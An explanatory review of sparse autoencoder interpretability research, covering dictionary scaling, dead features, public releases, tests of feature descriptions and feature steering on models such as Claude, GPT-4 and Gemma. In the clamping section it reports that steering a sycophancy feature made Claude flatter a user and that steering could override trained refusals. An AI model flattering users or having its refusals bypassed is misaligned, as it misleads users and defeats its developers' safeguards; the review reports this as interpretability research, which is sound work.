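L(n, k) = 0.61 × k^0.26 × n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 × k^(−0.085)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when k is larger. The second term does not depend on n, so it acts as a floor. Some values calculated from the formula:

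| Active features (k) | Error with 131,072 features | Error with 16.8 million features | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The values for 16.8 million features are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their 16-million-feature autoencoder to convergence, so they left it out of the fit.

The error floor surprised them, because a large enough dictionary could in principle reconstruct everything. They guess that part of each activation is unstructured noise. When they trained autoencoders on random numbers, extra features reduced the error very slowly, with an exponent of −0.04 compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 Small. The height of the floor is uncertain, because it is 0.09 in the first formula but about 0.16 or more in the second for every k they tested.

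Larger language models are also harder to decompose. Gao and colleagues compared a series of models with GPT-4's design but different amounts of training compute, keeping k at 32. The larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly.

### Features that never activate

Many of the features in a large dictionary may be dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was not active on any of 10 million sample tokens. The results for Claude 3 Sonnet got much worse with size:

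| Features | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The last step multiplied the size of the dictionary by eight but the number of live features by only about four. The GPT-4 run suggests that most of the dead features were wasted. Gao and colleagues used the same 10-million-token test and found only 7% dead, which leaves about 15 million live features, more than in the Claude dictionary, which is nominally twice as large. Some of the dead features in the Claude dictionary may still stand for very rare concepts, since a feature that is active on one token in 100 million would usually fail this test.

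Up to 90% of features died when Gao and colleagues did nothing to prevent it. Two changes helped most. They started each feature with its encoder weights pointing in the same direction as its decoder vector, so that it initially detects what it adds back. They also used the extra loss term for dead features described earlier, which typically trains 512 of them at a time and adds about 10% to the compute. Anthropic's 2024 recipe already matched the starting directions, so this evidently wasn't enough on its own at 34 million features. A later recipe in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also sets the starting weights so that roughly 10,000 features are active on each token, presumably to give more of them a chance to learn early.

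The choice of training text also matters. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a 2024 project on an 8-billion-parameter chat model. A mixture of chat, instructions and web text produced more varied features than chat alone, but far more of them were dead or almost never active. For the same amount of text, a more varied mixture has fewer examples of each concept, and Goodfire conjectures that this left many features undertrained.

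### The runs from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, Anthropic published its three dictionaries trained on the chat version of Claude 3 Sonnet that the public was using at the time. The larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. All three averaged fewer than 300 active features per token and explained at least 65% of the variance. Anthropic withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots, citing safety and competition.

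OpenAI followed in June with *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced 16 million features. The training run used 40 billion tokens in passages of 64 tokens each, a length that Gao and colleagues thought might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. OpenAI released the training code, a viewer for the GPT-4 features and autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, but not the GPT-4 autoencoder.

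Outside researchers could not repeat either run, because training an autoencoder requires access to the model's activations. Goodfire instead trained dictionaries on two of Meta's open models and released them with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Goodfire reports that the 70B dictionary reads activations from layer 50 and has an average of 121 active features per token. The public versions were moderated, and Goodfire offered safety researchers the unmoderated ones on request.

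Goodfire then moved to DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents the first public autoencoders for any model of that size, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Few independent researchers can run R1, so Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* also provides databases of the text on which each feature was most active.

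Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, covers far more of each model with smaller dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features at each site in the Gemma 3 models. At four layers of each model, they also trained dictionaries of up to a million features, but only on the residual stream. Google DeepMind reported storing about 110 petabytes of data for the project, more than 3,000 times what Goodfire stored for one layer of Kimi. For the chat versions of Gemma, McDougall and colleagues trained the finished dictionaries further on the chat models' own replies, which was faster than starting over.

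In 2026, Goodfire trained an autoencoder on three billion activations from Kimi and used its features to change the model's reasoning as it was being generated. The account is mostly about engineering and gives no feature count, L0 or variance explained. Without those figures, it is weak evidence about the quality of the dictionary, though it is good evidence that the pipeline works on a trillion-parameter model.

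Chinese laboratories have also trained dictionaries for their own models. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Team released *Qwen-Scope*, which covers every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. Each dictionary has between about 32,000 and 128,000 features, and almost all of the dictionaries finished training with a negligible number of dead features. The Qwen Team discarded activations of extreme length, most often from the first token of a passage, because they destabilised training. Each dictionary is small, but the total size across all layers is large. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the autoencoders for just one of the two values of k have about 54 billion weights in total, twice as many as the model itself.

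*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a small independent project that trained its dictionaries on only 110 million tokens of code per layer. Its developers use the features to help train a second model that drafts text for the main one. They also kept the checkpoints from 50 million tokens, because those reconstruct the model's reasoning text better. The extra training on code evidently made the dictionaries worse at reconstructing other text.

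| Model | Where the dictionary attaches | Features | Training tokens | L0 | Variance explained | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 1M, 4M, 34M | – | under 300 | at least 65% | Examples for features |
| GPT-4 | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through | 16M | 40 billion | fixed by k | – | Code and feature viewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 50 | – | – | 121 | – | Autoencoder |
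| DeepSeek R1 | Layer 37 | – | – | – | – | Two autoencoders, databases of examples |
| Gemma 3, up to 27B | Three sites in every layer | 16K to 1M | – | 10 to 150 | varies by site and L0 | All autoencoders |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Residual stream, one layer | – | 3 billion | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, up to 35B | Residual stream, every layer | 32K to 128K | – | 50 or 100 | – | All autoencoders |
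| Qwen3.8-27B, code only | Every layer | 41K | 110 million per layer | 50 | – | All autoencoders |

The dictionaries with more than ten million features were trained on closed models, and each covers a single layer. The open releases that cover whole models have at most about a million features per dictionary. Independent researchers can therefore test the method thoroughly, but not on the dictionaries that produced its most famous results.

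### The current Claude, GPT and Gemini models

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are several generations old. There seems to be no equally detailed public account of a dictionary for the Claude, GPT or Gemini models in use at the end of 2026. Companies sometimes mention such work briefly in safety reports or research notes, so some details may be public but hard to find. Google DeepMind's large open release covers Gemma but not Gemini.

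Even the 2024 accounts left out the size of the language model, which makes it difficult to apply their results to other models. For current models, an outsider would also need to know which layers the company covers, how many features are live and how much variance they explain. If the GPT-4 trend still holds, dictionaries must grow with the models to keep the same error, and without those figures outsiders cannot tell whether they have.

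## Testing whether a feature matches its description

The features in a trained dictionary have no names. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, feature 31,164,353 is only a direction and a strength on each token, and someone has to read the text on which it is active to work out that it stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. Such a description can be wrong in two ways. The feature has poor specificity if it is often active on text unrelated to the bridge, and poor sensitivity if it is often inactive on text about the bridge.

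### How a feature gets a description

Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so language models write most of the descriptions, a practice called automated interpretability. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical pipeline. The team ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens, listed their strengths, and asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open chat model, to summarise the pattern. The same model then used the description to make predictions about other passages, and the accuracy of those predictions was the description's score. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated that using it on 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300, compared with about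 $200,000 for earlier methods.

Much of the saving comes from cheaper scoring. Simulation is the oldest of the three main scores, and Paulo and colleagues introduced the other two:

| Score | What the scoring model gets | What it predicts | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The description and a passage | The feature's strength on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | The description and a passage | Whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage | $588 |
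| Fuzzing | The description and a passage with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens fit the description | $676 |

The costs are for Llama 3.1 70B and 100 passages per feature. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, as in the 2023 work on Pythia. Detection and fuzzing scores are the share of correct answers on equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

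A description can score well on one test and badly on another. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature's description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could match the description to a verb that was already marked, but almost any passage contains such a verb, so the description was useless for picking out passages where the feature was active. Another description, about web links with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could identify the links but not which part of each link the feature was active on. Across 81 descriptions rated by humans, fuzzing scores agreed most closely with the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

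For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, the median model-written description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51 on both. Human-written descriptions of 100 features scored 0.75 and 0.74, about the same as the model-written ones.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because half the test passages are active, while most features are active on less than 0.1% of real text. Suppose a description matches 90% of active passages and 10% of inactive ones, for a detection score of 0.90. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, 100 of them active, it would match 90 active passages and 9,990 inactive ones. Random inactive passages are also easy to reject. If a feature is active on "bank" only in the financial sense, they will rarely include a river bank, so a description that just mentions the word "bank" would pass. Paulo and colleagues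 acknowledge this problem and suggest testing each description on passages that activate similar features.

### Specificity in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested specificity by having Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, rate how well a feature's description fit passages on which the feature was active. A score of 3 meant the description cleanly identified the active text, 2 that it was only loosely related or applied to nearby text, 1 that it was vaguely related to the passage, and 0 that it was irrelevant. They collected roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features and compared the ratings with how strongly the feature was active.

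The ratings were consistently high where the features were strongly active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones extended to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure was strongly active on trains, ferries and tunnels, but weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

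The drift has several possible explanations. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, or how central an example is to the concept. The dictionary may have separated two concepts imperfectly, or interference between directions may be contributing to the activations. The description may also be slightly wrong in a way that only shows up at low strengths. The ratings can't distinguish these explanations. Templeton and colleagues worry little about the weakest activations, since the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. But because of the drift, knowing only that a feature is active is weaker evidence that the concept is present than knowing it is strongly active. They chose the four features because their descriptions were simple, so the ratings aren't an estimate for the whole dictionary.

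The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to more than the English name. It was active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The team also tested the feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every example they show, it had the highest average strength of any feature in the dictionary.

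To test a feature that seemed to detect errors in code, the researchers changed one thing at a time. The feature was active on a Python function that misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It was also active on the same bug in C and in Scheme, so it isn't specific to Python. It was not active on "turn rihgt" in a set of English walking directions, so it isn't a general typo detector. It was also active on code errors that weren't typos, such as a division by zero and a request to repeat a message −1 times. Its strongest examples included array overflows and assertions that 1 equals 2. These comparisons are better evidence than a rating because each one rules out a particular simpler description. They don't show that the feature covers every code error, and the team suspects that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

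A third feature, active on the names of functions that add numbers, is even harder to explain by surface text. It was active on "bar" when "bar" was defined to add, and inactive when "bar" was defined to multiply. It was also active when "bar" called a second function that did the adding. Holding these features at fixed strengths changes Claude's output too, which is separate evidence about what they do.

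### Comparing features with neurons

There would be little reason to train a sparse autoencoder if its features only copied individual neurons, which researchers can read directly. Templeton and colleagues correlated the activations of randomly sampled features from their million-feature dictionary with those of every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also inspected the best matches by hand and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the features and the neurons.

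Features could differ from neurons without being easier to understand, so the two were also compared on interpretability. Claude 3 Opus described 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predicted their activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better on average for the features. Random features also scored higher on the 0-to-3 rubric. In a manual look at 50 of each, the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

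Paulo and colleagues found the same on open models. They made the neurons sparser first, by counting only the 32 most active neurons on each token, which improved the neurons' scores but not by enough:

| Model | Units | Median fuzzing | Median detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
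| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |

So in 2024, under these scores, features had a clear lead, though work from 2026 reopens the comparison.

### Why sensitivity is harder to measure

To check specificity, researchers can read the passages on which a feature is active. To check sensitivity, they also need passages that contain the concept but leave the feature inactive, which they can't find by looking at the feature's own examples. They could search for passages that match the description, or write some. But if a feature described as "harmful requests" stays inactive on a passage containing one, either it has missed a harmful request or it represents something narrower than the description. Templeton and colleagues give the difficulty of finding passages and this ambiguity as reasons why they had no scalable test of sensitivity. The Wikipedia sentences were a basic check on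 one feature with an unusually well-defined concept.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided the second problem by not using a description. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature and asked for ten new ones of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. People who compared the texts without knowing their origin judged 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The failures were therefore mostly due to the feature rather than to how GPT-4.1-mini wrote the passages.

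In a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, most features were active on most of the new passages that fit their descriptions. But of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of these passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. An auditor who relied on those 23 features would miss most of the text that fits their descriptions. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

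The true averages may well be lower. Tian and colleagues could only test features that were active at least 15 times in two million tokens and stayed active on short excerpts. At the largest size, this excluded 79% of features, including the rare ones that are the main reason to train a large dictionary.

### Features that drop out under paraphrase

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured how often a feature in a TopK autoencoder drops out of the top k when a text is reworded. They had a language model write two paraphrases of each of 150 short texts and checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the meaning. They then ran the texts through GPT-2, averaged the activations over each text, and counted how often a feature active on the original was still active on the paraphrase.

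With 3,072 features and k = 32, the figure for rare features was 65.0%. With 12,288 features and k = 128, it was 58.5%. Common features barely suffered, going from 99.8% to 95.6%. To separate the two changes, the team trained autoencoders with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k:

| What varies | Settings | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Active features (k) | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
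| Dictionary size | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Almost all of the decline came from k, even though a larger k improved the reconstruction. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to features crowding near the cutoff. At the largest setting, the features in 128th and 129th place had nearly the same score on 54% of the texts, compared with 10% for the small dictionary with k = 32. When the scores are that close, a slight change of wording is enough to swap the two features. Among active features of all kinds, the group closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and the group farthest from it 0.6% of the time. A larger k also admits weaker features, so some of the decline may come from counting these rather than from strong features becoming less reliable.

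Their repair adds a term to the training loss. For each feature i that is active on an original text, it looks at the feature's score a_i on the paraphrase x′:

L_rank = λ × average of max(0, γ − (a_i(x′) − B(x′)))

B is a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff, and γ is a small margin, 0.01. The term is zero if the feature's score stays clearly above those eight scores, and it grows as the feature's score falls below them. Adding the term raised the sensitivity of rare features from 58.5% to 70.7%. On 856 texts not used to choose the settings, sensitivity rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, while the reconstruction error barely changed (0.880 to 0.888). Widening the gap at the cutoff for every text instead lowered sensitivity by 15.6 points and quadrupled the reconstruction error.

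The gain did not carry over well to other models. It was 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already 93%, and the repair caused a 0.8-point loss on Gemma 2 9B. The GPT-2 figures should also be read with caution. Changing the texts alone lowered the baseline by 12 points, more than the repair gained on the new texts. "Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, and nearly three quarters of the live features were rarer than that and left out. The autoencoders were also trained on single tokens but tested on averages over whole texts.

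The basic problem also occurs in autoencoders that don't use TopK. In a public JumpReLU dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, features just above their threshold dropped out on 62% of paraphrases, and those far above it on 1.5%. The effect of the number of active features is less clear. Tian and colleagues found that among Gemma dictionaries of the same size, those with more active features had higher average sensitivity, the opposite of the GPT-2 result. They used different autoencoders, included different features and wrote new passages instead of paraphrases, so it's hard to know which change explains the opposite result.

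### How a mixed feature can look clean

Most descriptions are based on a feature's strongest examples, but the strongest examples for a random direction usually have something in common too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a 2021 experiment on BERT, an older language model. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for the model's own coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and only 14% of random sets of sentences. So top examples do tend to share something, but this doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

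A description based only on a feature's strongest examples can also miss part of what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top examples were about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The description based on them scored 0.74 on detection. When they sampled examples of all strengths, the description also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93. The feature evidently responds largely to the letters "buff". But wider sampling can also produce a worse description. For another feature, the top examples led to a description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

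*Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that if a feature responds to several unrelated things, its description will depend on which of them dominates the top examples. *FADE* (2025) found that some descriptions had gaps because the text used to write them left out things such as line breaks. Even a sample of 10 million tokens may not contain a feature's strongest triggers. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), a model that writes text on request produced passages that activated 31% of the tested features more strongly than anything in a sample of that size.

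These problems are well known, but many projects still describe features from their strongest passages without reporting any test of the descriptions. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, had GPT5-mini describe 36,864 features from their 16 strongest passages each, and reported no scores for the descriptions. GPT5-mini described one feature as responding to short label-like tokens, including file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". The feature could equally be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated kinds of token.

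Some faults don't show up in any single description. In *DECODE* (2026), a person reviewing automatic descriptions compared two features. One was active on "state", and the other on "station", "static" and "Stanford", apparently on every word starting with "sta" except "state". Both descriptions were accurate, but the boundary between the features was arbitrary. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports features that were active on a very large share of tokens, or mostly on the marker at the start of a text, though nothing in their descriptions suggested this.

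### Whether the scores can be trusted

A model that scores its own description of a feature may repeat the mistake it made when writing it. Paulo and colleagues used Llama for both jobs in their main experiments, and Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus for both when studying another Claude model. Human-written descriptions received similar scores, which suggests that the model-written ones aren't badly biased, but a language model also scored the human descriptions. Human review is only a limited help. In *DECODE*, a reviewer who read the descriptions that several models agreed on before reading the examples tended to be anchored by those descriptions.

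A scorer can also do well without reading the description. Chen (2026) showed this in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, using fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The software marks too many tokens in passages that don't activate the feature, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in passages that do. A rule that only counts marks, given the number in inactive passages, was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

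However, the language models apparently weren't counting marks. When Chen gave both kinds of passage matching numbers of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of the Llama model he re-ran changed by only 0.001. On newly cut passages without such clues, a commercial model's simulation score was 0.331 with the right description and 0.013 with a description from another feature. So descriptions carry information about features, but not enough to predict them closely.

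Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, and their wording. They measured stability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

stability = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within a feature)

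A stability of 1 means that a feature always gets the same score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. When only the choice of examples changed, stability was below 0.4 for every score on both models tested, and about zero for simulation. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw of examples overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance, except under fuzzing. Changing the model that wrote the descriptions affected detection less, with stability of 0.75 and 0.85. Fuzzing was the least reliable score overall, even though it had agreed best with human ratings in 2024.

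Averages were more stable. The mean detection score on the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. The large gap between features and neurons is therefore more believable than a difference of two or three points between dictionaries, or a score of 0.9 for any one feature.

A low score doesn't always mean that a feature is meaningless. Paulo and colleagues found a feature with a detection score of just 0.6 whose examples had no simple pattern, but when they activated it artificially, the model wrote words about reputation.

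## Testing whether features influence the model's output

A feature could be active every time a program adds two numbers and still play no part in how the model works out the answer. Researchers can test whether it plays a part by changing the feature's strength while the model runs, or by estimating the effect of such a change.

### Clamping, ablation and attribution

Clamping holds a feature at a chosen strength. Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, changed one feature's strength in the reconstruction, added the error back, and let the later layers run as usual. Everything else cancels out, so the whole edit comes down to adding a multiple of the feature's direction:

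x′ = x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

Here f_i(x) is the feature's natural strength, d_i is its direction and c is the chosen strength. They made this edit at every token, including those in the user's question, and expressed c as a multiple of the highest strength the feature had reached on the training text. Clamping a feature at a high strength tests whether its direction is enough to produce a behaviour.

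Ablation is the same edit with c = 0, at a single token. It has an effect only if the feature is already active, so it tests whether the model's answer to a particular prompt depends on the feature. The drawback is the compute required, because every active feature at every token needs a separate run of the model.

Attribution estimates the same effect without those runs. The researcher picks two possible next tokens and computes the gradient g, which describes how the first token's lead over the second responds to small changes in the activation. Removing feature i changes the activation by f_i(x) d_i, so the estimated effect is

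attribution_i = f_i(x) × (g · d_i)

If a feature has strength 4 and g · d_i is 0.5, the feature contributes an estimated 2 points to the lead. This estimate assumes that the slope stays at 0.5 as the feature's strength falls to zero. If the lead instead stops growing once the feature passes strength 3, the slope at strength 4 is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though ablating the feature would remove its whole contribution.

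In their case studies on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature and found a correlation of 0.8 between attribution scores and the effects of ablation. Attribution is therefore good enough for shortlisting features to ablate, which is how they often used it.

One of the prompts asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Ablating the features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers reduced the lead of "Sacramento" over "Albany" more than ablating any others. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation strength and the California feature 97th, so looking only at the most active features would have missed them. Of the ten features with the largest ablation effects, eight were in the top ten by attribution but only three were in the top ten by activation strength.

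On a prompt about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered most, while the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the features they found mainly reflected the input or the output, with no visible steps in between.

### What happened when Anthropic clamped features

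The addition feature from the previous section gives the clearest result. The researchers showed Claude a function that returns x times y, called it with 1 and 2, and asked for the output. Normally Claude answers 2. With the addition feature clamped to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The feature's description predicts this specific error, whereas general damage to the model could have produced any wrong answer.

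Raising or lowering the code error feature changed Claude's output. With the feature at three times its maximum activation, Claude responded to a correct program with an invented error message. With the feature at minus five times its maximum, Claude responded to the program with the misspelled variable by giving the result the correct program would have produced. At the same setting, with one extra prompt symbol at the end of the input, it rewrote the code without the bug, though this depended on the details of the prompt.

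Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation made Claude describe itself as the bridge. Setting a feature for sycophantic praise to five times its maximum led Claude to call a user an unmatched genius for coining "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, Claude had correctly identified the phrase as an old saying. Steering could also override refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model.

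### The problem with extreme values

Templeton and colleagues write that interesting results typically required strengths outside the range they had observed. They suspect this is because a feature is normally active alongside several related ones, so one feature on its own has to be much stronger to have the same effect. At around 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

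Pushing an activation to values that ordinary text never produces weakens the evidence considerably. It shows that a direction *can* change the model's behaviour, but the model may not normally use the direction that way. Negative values have the same problem, because the encoder never gives a feature a strength below zero. The bridge persona is the least informative case, because Claude does not normally claim to be a bridge, so there is no ordinary behaviour to explain.

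The evidence for the addition feature is stronger. It was among the ten features with the strongest attributions when Claude ran code containing an addition function, with features active at their natural strengths. Together, the two results make a decent case that the model uses the feature for addition, though neither would be very convincing alone.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested how practical steering is, using 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. Accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed fairly steady for steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that range. If the units are the same as in the earlier work, the bridge demonstration used a factor well outside this range.

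The effects were hard to predict even when features were set between −5 and 5. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, but raised the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. Anthropic points out that it identified the features from the contexts in which they are active, which doesn't guarantee that their effects on the output will match those contexts. It also suggests that adding a direction could create internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model.

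### AxBench

These results don't show whether features are a good way to steer a model. Templeton and colleagues tried a simple alternative, subtracting the activations on a few examples without a concept from those on a few examples with it. In most cases the resulting direction failed to steer Claude as intended, even where the feature had worked. But they used only the few examples that had helped them find the feature, and they did not claim the comparison was rigorous.

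*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison with more data. It used two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the published feature descriptions for Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries. Methods that needed training were trained on 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. Each method then had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ten ordinary instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for the test.

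A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes it zero. A response that is fluent and about the concept but doesn't address the question therefore scores zero.

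| Method | How it steers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuned edits to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuned additions to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained both to detect and to produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
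| Sparse autoencoder | The direction of one feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | The direction of a trained classifier | 0.098 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as sparse autoencoders. The simple difference vector had a smaller lead over them. It won 58.7% of the head-to-head comparisons, counting ties as half a win, so the two methods were fairly close on many concepts.

Prompting is a demanding baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The comparison with ReFT-r1 reflects worse on sparse autoencoders, since ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a single direction and scored more than three times as high.

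Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor feature descriptions explain at least part of the result. The automatic descriptions tend to name particular tokens and miss broader concepts, so the benchmark may have tested features on concepts they didn't represent. They tried to correct for this by choosing the feature that best separated the labelled examples. The average score fell slightly, to 0.157, so a feature can evidently be good at detecting a concept without being good at producing it.

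### Did AxBench pick the wrong features?

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that the effect of steering depends on which features are chosen. It distinguishes input features, which track what is in the text, from output features, which push the model towards particular words. One input feature was active on the word "primary", and turning it up made Gemma repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". Turning up an output feature for hair, in a later layer, produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

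To find output features, researchers took the 20 tokens that each feature's direction promotes most, amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and measured the highest probability and rank that any of those tokens reached. Features in the first half of the model mostly scored near zero, and high scores appeared in the last third. Few features were both strong input features and strong output features.

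When Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B using only features with high output scores, the steering scores were 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Without this filter, they were 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering multiplied them by about 1.9 and 1.2. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140 without the filter, so much of the improvement over AxBench was not due to filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge could explain why their unfiltered scores were higher.

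The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because the filter discards concepts whose features look unpromising, while the scores for prompting and fine-tuning cover all concepts. Prompting still scored about 1.07 on both layers.

A different filter had a similar effect on the smaller model. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. This selection method raised the average score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328. The relative gain was smallest on the 9B model.

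Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions instead. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and looked for features whose activity matched the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Adding the output score to the selection criteria helped only modestly, so much of the improvement must have come from better matches between features and labels.

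This is good evidence that AxBench understated what a well-labelled feature can do, but weaker evidence about steering towards a concept chosen in advance, because the method starts from whichever features match a tag best. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that their features came close to prompting at including the concept in the answer, so the remaining gap with prompting presumably comes mostly from fluency and following instructions. They describe feature steering as "controlled" damage to the model and consider it more useful for checking labels than for products.

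Steering with a feature's direction may not be the best way to produce that feature's effect. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) used an autoencoder to measure which features a steering vector activates, then searched for vectors that activate the intended feature with few side effects. These vectors balanced steering and coherence better than the feature directions did.

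### Predicting which features will steer

Testing every candidate by steering is slow, so it would help to predict which ones will work. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a preliminary Anthropic report from May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner looked at which later features each candidate feeds into. They ranked these connections by the weights between the two features, adjusted for how often the features are active together. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary that approximates the MLPs of many layers at once.

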